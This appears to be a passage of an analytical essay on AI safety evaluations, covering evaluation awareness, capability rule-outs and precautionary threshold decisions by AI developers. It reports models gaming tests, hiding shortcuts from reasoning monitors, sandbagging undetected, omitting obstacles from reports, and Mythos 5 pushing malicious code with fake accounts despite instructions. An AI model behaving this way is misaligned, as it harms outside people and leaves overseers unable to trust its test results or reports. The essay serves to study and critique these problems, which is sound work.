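In a small outside experiment, one of the newest models cheated much less when told it was in a benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Someone who ran only the labelled version could have wrongly concluded that Fable 5.2 cheats less than 10% of the time.

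The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one honeypot. The 34% isn't a rate for ordinary use either, because the model might have suspected that the unlabelled version was also a test. But peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on an ordinary benchmark task with a flawed grader, and it exploited the flaw. Across the author's set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 had cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet the author's impression was that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

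### When a lower rate is ambiguous

Observed misbehaviour can also fall because testers can see less of it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied its shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

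Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from the model mentioning a smaller share of its shortcuts. If the two percentages are shares of all the shortcuts taken, then for every 100 shortcuts before the change there were about 54 after it, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 20. On that reading, the model did take fewer shortcuts, but the drop was smaller than the 61% suggests, and the remaining shortcuts were harder to find. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

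This bears on how to measure evaluation awareness, although it was not an instance of it. The easiest way to look for awareness is to search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. If training happened to discourage such remarks, the count would fall even if the model still recognised the tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that, of the kinds of evidence they consider, these remarks are the most exposed to training pressure.

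In the second example, UK AISI discovered in July 2026 that models in one of its hacking exercises had acted against real people and organisations. It had run the exercise 122 times across several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as was then its standard practice, and the safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

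Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run for the institute without an internet connection. During long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all sixteen, it still continued the attack, or preparations for one, in every run. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it carried on in 3 of 25 runs.

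If the institute had only asked Mythos 5 what it thought of such an attack, the result would have looked reassuring. The gap between the model's answers and its actions resembles an Evaluation Differential, but it doesn't depend on the model recognising a test.

The institute then built 100 simulated hacking scenarios and ran eight models several times on each. It recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when they did not, why they stopped.

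| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
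| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The zeros for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 support different conclusions. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be impractical, so it might attack if that were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it shouldn't attack, which is better evidence of good behaviour if its stated reasons were its real ones.

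Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are all newer than Mythos 5, and on these numbers Anthropic had nearly eliminated the problem. But the newer models also suspected that their alignment was being tested far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit better alignment for the fall, because greater awareness might explain it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on which of the two caused it.

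Better alignment and suspicion of being tested may both have contributed to the newer models' near-zero rates. The models' stated reasons give some support to the first explanation, but a model that suspected an alignment test would have good reason to write the same thing. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise that Anthropic built after its own incidents, but they still took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs. Their near-zero rates may therefore be specific to the institute's scenarios.

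Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish evaluation awareness from *simulation awareness*, a model's belief that the systems around it are not real. Simulation awareness can bias results the other way, because a model might do things in a simulation that it would not do to a real person. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may be too high for real systems. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. Mythos 5 had called its real victim simulated, and OpenAI has found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real.

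At Mythos 5's release in June, Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "very low", compared with "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. The unsuccessful attack on a small software project shows that the pre-release alignment audits were a poor guide to what Mythos 5 would do in a long hacking task with internet access, though it doesn't refute a rating that concerns catastrophes.

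The audits probably missed this more because of the gap in their coverage than because the model recognised the tests. Mythos 5 rarely voiced suspicion in the institute's scenarios, and even when asked afterwards what the scenarios were for, it identified an alignment test only 45% of the time. It attacked in most of them anyway. Developers can now run long hacking tests on every new model, but newer models are more likely to recognise them.

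### What recent system cards report

In the highlights of its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra". It also reports that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, though it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores indicate a decline in alignment, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. His conclusion follows if evaluation awareness suppresses misbehaviour in those tests, but if awareness has no effect, similar scores indicate similar alignment. OpenAI lists the two findings separately in the highlights and doesn't say there whether awareness affected the scores.

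OpenAI also reports that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning. This makes it harder to tell from that reasoning whether the model recognises a test.

Anthropic also looks for signs of test awareness inside the model. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored the signs of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tools linked awareness to a specific choice the model made. Of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, 43% reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). This figure is more useful than a count of the suspicions the model stated, because it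 includes recognition the model didn't state and excludes suspicions that had no visible effect.

But the figure doesn't show what the model would have done without that awareness. cheema credits Anthropic with acknowledging that awareness lowers its confidence, but objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. This omission matters a great deal for a null result. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts found no instance of some behaviour, and awareness affected a choice in 43% of them. If awareness is unrelated to how likely the model would otherwise have been to show the behaviour, a reader can discard those transcripts, and the upper bound rises only from 0.3% to about 0.5%. If awareness prevented the behaviour in all of them, the true rate could be above 43%.

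Despite the model's higher awareness of being tested, Anthropic kept its rating of misalignment risk for Mythos 5.2 at "low". Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The rating also depends on safeguards, so a large unmeasured difference between how the model behaves when it recognises a test and when it doesn't would weaken the case for the rating but not necessarily make it wrong.

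Recognising a test can also distort measurements of ability, since a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" within its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested and measure how its behaviour changes, as OpenAI and Apollo did, come closer to answering the objection that the model behaved well because it recognised the test than counts of how often awareness occurs. If a developer published the rate of misbehaviour with awareness suppressed next to the ordinary rate, readers could see roughly how much a good result depended on awareness. The estimate would be rough because the intervention might miss some of the awareness or disturb the model in other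 ways, and it would not give the rate of misbehaviour in real use. To measure that rate, developers also have to look for misbehaviour in real use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test but the developer has less control over what it is asked to do.

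## "Does not meet the threshold": how developers argue that a capability is absent

A threshold determination usually concerns what a model could do, or could help someone else do, whereas tests of behaviour measure what it tends to do. To argue from test results that a model lacks a dangerous capability, developers use a *rule-out*. Its premises are that any model with the capability could do a certain task, and that this model can't do the task even when testers make a serious effort to get its best performance.

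Rule-outs appeal to developers because they can infer that a model lacks a dangerous capability from its failure at an easier task, without testing the capability directly. People reason the same way when they conclude that someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel. A model that can't find the mistake in an ordinary lab protocol is unlikely to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and testing it on the protocol is much safer.

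Anthropic made an argument of this kind in 2025 about "pwn" challenges, hacking exercises in which the model must find an input that exploits a running program. It wrote that consistent success in them "is likely a minimum requirement for models to meaningfully assist in cyber operations", because real systems usually run more complex software, change quickly and resist repeated break-in attempts. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, quotes the passage in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critical review on AI Lab Watch from June 2025.

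The first premise is false if a model could be dangerous without being able to do the task. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into an outside organisation in January 2026 gained administrator access with a password it had found. A model that had failed every pwn challenge could have taken that step.

Heron has the same problem, because a model might help a novice a lot even if it can't complete a whole attack alone.

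Heron's developers might make a stronger argument from one of the three single steps that Heron failed. Suppose the step is reprogramming a pump controller without setting off its alarm. If every attack on a waterworks requires that step, and no novice could do it or easily find help with it elsewhere, then Heron's failure at it would be stronger evidence that Heron does not meet the threshold than its failures at whole attacks. The developers would still have to show that the step is a bottleneck, which requires knowledge of waterworks rather than of Heron.

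The second premise is that the model can't do the task, but testers only observe that it didn't. It may have the ability but have failed because they gave it poor tools or too few attempts, or because it refused to help.

A developer also can't rule out a capability with a test that the model passes. A test is *saturated* when models score so high that it can no longer show they lack the capability. Passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but the developer then needs a harder test or a different argument for safety. Anthropic acknowledged this limitation of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, when it tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, but left the caveat out of its report on the next models.

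Developers can avoid most of the dispute about necessity by testing something close to the danger itself. In July 2026, OpenAI placed its GPT-5.6 models below the Critical level in cybersecurity. It reported that the two stronger models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. Such attacks are very close to what OpenAI means by Critical, so the remaining doubts mainly concern elicitation and the number of attempts. Even a sound rule-out applies only to the model tested, and eight weeks later OpenAI published a card placing GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level.

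### "Below the threshold" and "no evidence that it is above"

To state that "the model is below the threshold", a developer needs evidence that rules out the model being above it. "We have no evidence that the model is above the threshold" is a weaker claim, because it describes only the developer's evidence and is true of any model that nobody has tested. A developer overstates its case if it publishes the first statement when its tests support only the second.

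In April 2025, OpenAI determined that o3 and o4-mini "do not reach the High threshold" in any category. It also wrote that, according to several biology tests, its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help with making a known biological threat, which would cross that threshold. It warned that its evaluations give "a lower bound for potential capabilities", because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more.

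These statements are consistent with one another, but together they make "does not reach" hard to support. A lower bound on a model's ability can't by itself show that the model is below a threshold, especially when the measured ability is just under it. To get from a lower bound to "does not reach", OpenAI would have to argue that the models' real ability exceeded their measured ability by less than the distance to the threshold, which was small if the models were on the cusp.

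OpenAI found that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It treated the danger as limited because experts already know a great deal and the High threshold concerns novices. The distinction between experts and novices is reasonable, but none of the four biology tests in the card measured how much a novice could achieve with the model.

The results of those tests were mixed. A version of o3 that OpenAI had trained not to refuse scored above 20% in every category of a test with long-form questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat, and OpenAI noted that the test was approaching saturation. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, every model beat the average human score of 40%, including the older GPT-4o. On a test of tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up only in a laboratory, o3 beat the 80th-percentile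 PhD expert, who scored 63%, but not the experts' consensus score of 80%.

The fourth test was harder for the models. It had 108 open-ended questions about serious errors in lab protocols, and 19 scientists with PhDs provided the human baseline. Every version of o3 and o4-mini scored below the scientists' consensus score of 54%, and all but one scored below the scientists' median of 42%. AI Lab Watch overlooks this when it describes o3 as matching or substantially outperforming the experts on everything except the long-form questions.

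Even so, Stein-Perlman's main objection holds. OpenAI didn't explain how it got from these four sets of scores to its conclusion, or what scores would have changed it. The virology test can't have ruled anything out, since even GPT-4o passed it. The protocol test could rule anything out only if a model had to match PhD scientists before it could meaningfully help a novice, and OpenAI didn't argue that it did. A novice would presumably score far below the median scientist, so a model scoring slightly below that median might still be very useful to a novice.

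Only o3 with web browsing and without refusals beat the median. Whether o3 did better than a typical expert therefore depended on the tools and training that the testers gave it. OpenAI had reason to be wary of this result, because it had adapted the questions from a published dataset and the models might have benefited from online discussion of them. But a person planning an attack would also have web access.

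The choice between the two statements determines the effect of a weak test. A developer that counts a model as below the threshold until tests show otherwise can easily get a negative determination by testing badly. Poor testing leads to stronger safeguards if the developer instead counts the model as above the threshold until tests rule that out. Developers have sometimes taken this second approach as a precaution when their evidence was unclear.

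### What the other reports of 2025 left out

Stein-Perlman found similar gaps at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in all three companies' conclusions about hacking.

According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities because it "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". This is a better argument than a list of quiz scores, because a person who can't get past a necessary stage can't finish. But a model that got people through most of the stages most of the time would still fit that description, and they might get past the remaining stage with help from somewhere else.

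DeepMind also published little evidence. It mentioned open-ended testing but shared results only from six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether DeepMind believed that the model was weaker than a human expert, that it would be safe even if it were stronger, or both.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It concluded that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but that Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern" for ASL-3, the level at which its policy required stronger safeguards. Anthropic stated thresholds for many individual tests, but Stein-Perlman objects that it mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. He calls two of the thresholds absurd, one for a set of bioweapons knowledge questions and one for an uplift experiment, which measures how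 much a model improves people's performance.

Anthropic also repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. This does little to support the conclusion, because a model can be weaker than a dangerous model and still be dangerous. The comparison would help if Anthropic had known that Opus 4 was only just above the threshold, but it hadn't established that Opus 4 was above it.

The conclusions about hacking varied more in quality. OpenAI placed o3 below High partly because the model did not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Given twelve attempts at each challenge, o3 solved 59% of them. Stein-Perlman notes that OpenAI's Deep Research had reached 70% without internet access and that OpenAI still didn't say what score would be sufficient. Without a stated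 cut-off, readers can't check whether "sufficiently" meant the same thing for each model.

OpenAI's second reason was stronger. It had built two simulated networks, the harder of which resembled a small online retailer's. The model started on one machine and had to reach sensitive data in cloud storage by chaining together several well-known techniques. OpenAI said the difficulty lay in finding the weaknesses and putting the steps in the right order. No model succeeded on either network, even when given a rough plan of the attack. A model that fails this task would probably be unable to break into a well-defended company by itself, so success on it is plausibly a necessary condition for autonomous attacks.

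When OpenAI supplied partial code for the solution, however, both o3 and o4-mini completed the retailer attack fairly reliably. The failures therefore support a conclusion only about attacks that the model carries out mostly alone, rather than with a skilled partner. This limit may not matter much, since anyone who could write the partial code would already be a capable hacker.

Anthropic called network challenges "key indicators for catastrophic risk". AI Lab Watch reports that Opus 4 solved two of the four challenges in one set, where Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. For a second set, which had three simulated networks, Anthropic said only that Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" than Sonnet 3.7, which had already succeeded on two of the three. Anthropic nevertheless considered dangerous capabilities ruled out, and its report didn't explain why the stronger results were still too weak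 to matter.

Stein-Perlman thought Gemini 2.5 Pro scored low enough on Google DeepMind's hacking evaluations to suggest that it lacked the capability. Even in this case, DeepMind didn't say what its thresholds were or what would have changed its conclusion.

The companies may have had reasons for these conclusions that they did not publish, and Stein-Perlman accepts that some of the decisions he criticises might be justified, or at least better than the published summaries suggest. In its 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that it withholds details of its biological threat scenarios because they could help an attacker, and that it shares them with selected outsiders for feedback. The risk of helping an attacker is a good reason not to publish a pathogen protocol, but a much weaker reason not to say what score on a hacking test, such as 70%, would have changed the determination.

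### How much elicitation can change a score

Stein-Perlman argues that companies also underestimate their models by testing them badly, though he says his examples are cherry-picked because outsiders can't see enough to survey the practice systematically.

In one example, Anthropic tested two models on a subset of RE-Bench, METR's collection of AI research tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 and the older Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21. METR had previously measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset. The two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 therefore differed by 0.30, ten times the 0.03 difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

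METR got more than twice Anthropic's score from the same model. AI Lab Watch presumes that weaker elicitation by Anthropic explains the gap. Anthropic said its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's, and differences in infrastructure or scoring could account for part of the gap. But a company that can't explain such a gap is poorly placed to argue that a low score reflects a lack of ability.

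Meta found that its models did poorly on hacking tests and inferred that they were far from dangerous. Other researchers reran the tests but let the model reason step by step and use tools, and its score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman doesn't think the model was dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was probably true. But Meta's argument didn't support it, because Meta could have made the same argument about a dangerous model. In its next version of the tests, Meta listed the missing reasoning and tools as a limitation but kept the same method.

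The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in a fraction p of independent attempts. It fails all of k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a task on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, because 0.9^10 is about 0.35. A tester who gives it one attempt will therefore usually record a failure, even though a user who can keep trying will usually succeed.

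Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because a model with a 10% success rate "can likely be easily improved to achieve a much higher success rate". On this view, one success shows that the model has most of the necessary skill, whether or not anyone would try ten times in practice. A model with a 10% success rate would still fail all ten tries on a given task 35% of the time. A tester would need 29 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a success.

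The formula applies to each task separately, so an average over many tasks can mislead. If a model solves every task one time in ten, its average success rate is 10%, and ten attempts raise it to 65%. The average is also 10% if the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, but then more attempts change nothing. A reader needs the results for individual tasks, or the average at several values of k, to distinguish the two cases.

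Repeated attempts also help a user only if the user can recognise a success. A hacker knows when a break-in has worked, and a researcher can run ten versions of a program and keep the fastest. A novice with ten answers to a question about growing a virus may be unable to tell which is right, and trying each one could take weeks. A score based on many attempts is therefore a better guide to danger in hacking and AI research than in biology. A hacker's target may notice the failed attempts, as Anthropic's remark about repeated intrusions implies, but the hacker can avoid some detection by practising on a copy of the software.

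In 2025, the number of attempts developers allowed varied between evaluations. OpenAI gave o3 twelve attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge, but according to AI Lab Watch, both OpenAI and Anthropic allowed only one attempt at AI research tasks. Google DeepMind did the same at first and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research. When it recalculated the score to allow for several attempts, the result was about 0.72. If the first score were a success rate that was the same for every task, about eight attempts would raise the chance of at least one success from 15% to 72%. A reader who saw only the first score would have had a very different idea of the same model's ability.

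The same arithmetic weakens OpenAI's result on the simulated retailer network. OpenAI ran 30 trials with each level of help. No successes in 30 independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the success rate, and at that rate a model would have a 70% chance of breaking in at least once in 12 attempts. OpenAI warned that its method of calculating error ranges, which resamples the model's own attempts, can understate uncertainty when success rates are near 0% or 100%. With no successes, the method gives an error range of zero width, because every resample contains only failures.

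Refusals can also cause low scores. The versions of o3 and o4-mini that OpenAI intended to release refused every question about operational planning in the long-form biology test. A score of zero would have measured their willingness to answer, so OpenAI also tested versions trained to be helpful regardless. This is good practice, because users sometimes find ways around refusals, and a finding that a capability is absent is supposed to hold even when they do.

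A model might also hold back without refusing. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra has ever done so uninstructed. But ruling out a capability in a model with this ability requires assuming that the model was trying, which earlier rule-outs hardly needed to assume. The concern applies only to negative findings, since Astra could not have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity by doing badly.

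Some of the missing information has since become easier to find. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced single scores with curves that show how performance changes as the model spends more effort on reasoning. A curve that is still rising at the highest effort suggests that the test hasn't found the model's limit. If the curve has flattened well below the level that matters, the claim that the model lacks the capability is more convincing, though better tools might still improve the model's performance.

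### When the tasks are too easy

By mid-2026, the most capable models were solving tasks that testers had chosen for their difficulty. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some centred on research and development, hoping to quickly establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and generally did better than an early version of its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview.

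METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities of Mythos 5 with these tasks". Mythos 5 occasionally misinterpreted subtle instructions, but its failures were too rare or too uninformative for METR to say what it couldn't do. METR would have had to develop more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone.

METR still concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. The model's results were consistent with a roughly steady trend in capabilities, on which METR had background information from earlier models. Anthropic also shared a small amount of supporting evidence.

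The observed mistakes are the most direct part of this argument. A researcher who can't tell which measure of success matters will waste weeks on a long project, so automating research reliably plausibly requires this judgement. However, the evidence comes from only one task, and better prompting might have corrected the mistake.

The argument from the trend is harder to assess. If earlier models were well short of automating research, and Mythos 5 is about as far ahead of them as the trend predicts, then it probably falls short too. But the tasks that couldn't provide an upper bound are also poor at detecting a model well above the trend, because a much stronger model might have solved only a few more of the 38 tasks or produced much the same results. METR's confidence that the model was on the trend therefore depends partly on what Anthropic told it, and Anthropic wanted to release the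 model.

The word "likely" in METR's conclusion reflects incomplete evidence, and "fully and reliably" leaves open that Mythos 5 could do much of the work on such projects, or occasionally all of it. METR added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. "METR found that Mythos 5 can't automate AI research" would therefore be an inaccurate summary.

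Harder tasks would let developers rule out the capability again for a while, but the tasks have to be difficult in a way that matters for the danger. To prepare for models that might reach its Critical level in biology, OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. They helped it identify bottlenecks, such as designing something new, working in a wet laboratory and automating laboratory work, and choose tests for them. This is a sensible way to find tasks that a dangerous model would have to be able to do. In 2025, developers explained this part of their argument, why the tasks they tested were necessary, less than any other.

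### Two models, two determinations

In July 2026, OpenAI determined that none of its three GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, its category for models that could speed up AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI determined that Astra meets that threshold "while GPT-6.2 Sol does not reach the High threshold". Both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry.

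The passage gives no score for either model, no cut-off and no margin. It refers readers to a separate section on self-improvement for the evidence. There, as in the biology and cybersecurity sections, OpenAI lists the evaluations it used to assess the High threshold and the "additional informational assessments" under separate headings. This answers one of Stein-Perlman's complaints, since readers can at least tell which tests the determination depended on.

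The determination for Astra also makes the one for Sol easier to believe, provided that both models took the same tests. Astra is then a positive control, because its result shows that a model can cross OpenAI's threshold on these tests with the elicitation OpenAI used. With one model on each side, readers also have a rough idea of where the threshold is, which readers of the 2025 reports had to guess.

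That doesn't mean Sol is far below the threshold. Arguing that Sol is safe because it is weaker than Astra would repeat the flaw in Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 4 with Opus 4. The relevant comparison is between Sol's distance from the threshold and how much better it might do with more attempts or better tools. If the two models were only a few points apart, Sol's result would be much less reassuring than the contrast between "meets" and "does not reach" suggests.

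A weaker model can also make up some of the difference by trying more often. Twenty attempts at a 5% success rate give a 64% chance of at least one success, almost the same as ten attempts at 10%. If the weaker model costs half as much to run, a laboratory that can check results automatically may have little reason to prefer either one.

Mowshowitz is not surprised by the determination for Astra and praises OpenAI for admitting it "rather than dodging". He is less comfortable with the biology results. OpenAI placed both models at High, one level below Critical, and their scores on the tests for the High level were slightly lower than before. Newer models don't usually know less biology, and he worries that a model aware of being tested might be deliberately underperforming. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating but is "not so confident that they don't".

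## "Cannot rule out": what the phrase admits and what follows from it

A developer that "cannot rule out" a capability has not shown that its model lacks it. The phrase doesn't mean that the model has the capability, and it doesn't indicate how likely that is.

"We cannot rule out that the model meets our threshold" can be true whether the developer thinks the model very probably falls short or very probably meets it. Suppose the developer of a model called Heron writes "does not meet the threshold" only if it is at least 99% sure. In one case, sixty novices try to attack a simulated waterworks with Heron's help, and none gets past the first login. The staff put the chance that Heron meets the threshold at 2%, because better prompting might have brought out more capability. In another case, eighteen of twenty novices cut off the simulated water supply with Heron's help, and none of twenty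 others manages it without Heron. The staff are 97% sure that Heron meets the threshold and doubt only whether real waterworks are as easy to attack.

In conversation, someone who was 97% sure would not say "cannot rule out", so readers will probably assume that the chance is low, but the phrase doesn't guarantee it. Whether a company uses the phrase also depends on its standard of proof. A company that required only 95% confidence would have declared Heron below the threshold in the first version, so a company that often writes "cannot rule out" may simply be stricter than one that never does.

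### The precautionary decisions of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model released under the stronger protections of its ASL-3 Standard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and was adopting it "as a precautionary measure".

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. People with ordinary internet resources scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. This result was within the acceptable range, and every participant's plan contained critical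 failures. But Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3.

That caution was reasonable, because the control group's average had an error range of 13 percentage points either way. A score of 63% would be an uplift of more than five times if the true control average were 12%, but only 1.7 times if it were 38%. The same uncertainty applies to Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic placed below the threshold. Its measured uplift was 1.70 times, but it would have been 3.5 times with a control average of 12%. Anthropic could not confidently place either model from the trial alone, so the case for Sonnet 4 depended on other tests.

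Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also tested Opus 4 and saw substantially increased risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a bioweapon, but the model did poorly in other key parts.

Anthropic had another reason for the decision besides these results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had already decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not determined that they were necessary, because it wanted to have them ready early and start improving them. It might therefore have adopted the protections even if the tests had been more reassuring.

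The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around them and used more than 100 security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal. In its announcement, Anthropic said it might remove these protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

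OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI does "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI still treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, as a precaution.

OpenAI's wording is weaker than Anthropic's, because OpenAI says it has no definitive evidence that its model could help with a bioweapon, and that would also be true of a harmless tool. This lack of evidence can't justify safeguards, so OpenAI gave another reason. Its earlier models were already close to the High threshold, and it argued that several small increases in capability could together take a model across it. This is a good reason not to compare each new model only with the last one.

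The evidence about the model itself was mixed:

- ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. It had the highest score on the lab-protocol test, but this was still below the median scientist's 42%. OpenAI had also lowered o3's score on that test, previously 43%, after further efforts to remove contamination.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four, whereas o3 had averaged 1.5. On hard virology questions it failed, as o3 had.
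- Seven outside experts thought it could help graduate students with laboratory experience a great deal. But they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

The experts' findings raise more concern about trained users than about novices, the group the High threshold concerns. OpenAI included help to experts in its threat model as an additional danger.

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions for biology that could be used for good or harm. It also ran all of the agent's traffic through a classifier that passes anything about biology to a second model, which decides whether the user may see the answer. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught about 84% of the dangerous content. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a LessWrong post, points out that OpenAI's safety claim depended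 for the first time on its safeguards, and not just on the model's lack of dangerous capabilities.

Google's framework sets thresholds called "critical capability levels", each with a lower alert threshold as an early warning. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 1, 2025) reports that the model had reached the alert threshold for helping people with few resources to cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google needed further study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level. Because it could not "rule out" that the model had, Google launched it with additional safeguards.

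Google based this mainly on the model's general capabilities and the judgement of fifteen experts, eight from inside the company and seven from outside. The experts worked through attack scenarios and estimated that the model gave substantially more help than a web search with some stages. They disagreed about how likely an attack would be to succeed without the model.

In separate open-ended tests, Google found that Deep Think did not "consistently or completely enable progress through all key bottleneck steps". Google had used almost the same sentence about Gemini 2.5 Pro to argue that the capability was absent, but this time it gave more weight to the experts' estimates. This suggests that a finding worded this way was never enough to rule out the capability.

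Google's safeguards included blocking dangerous answers, automated monitoring followed by human review, and disabling abusive accounts. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed an internal safety case based on these safeguards before launch.

### Doubts that don't change a decision

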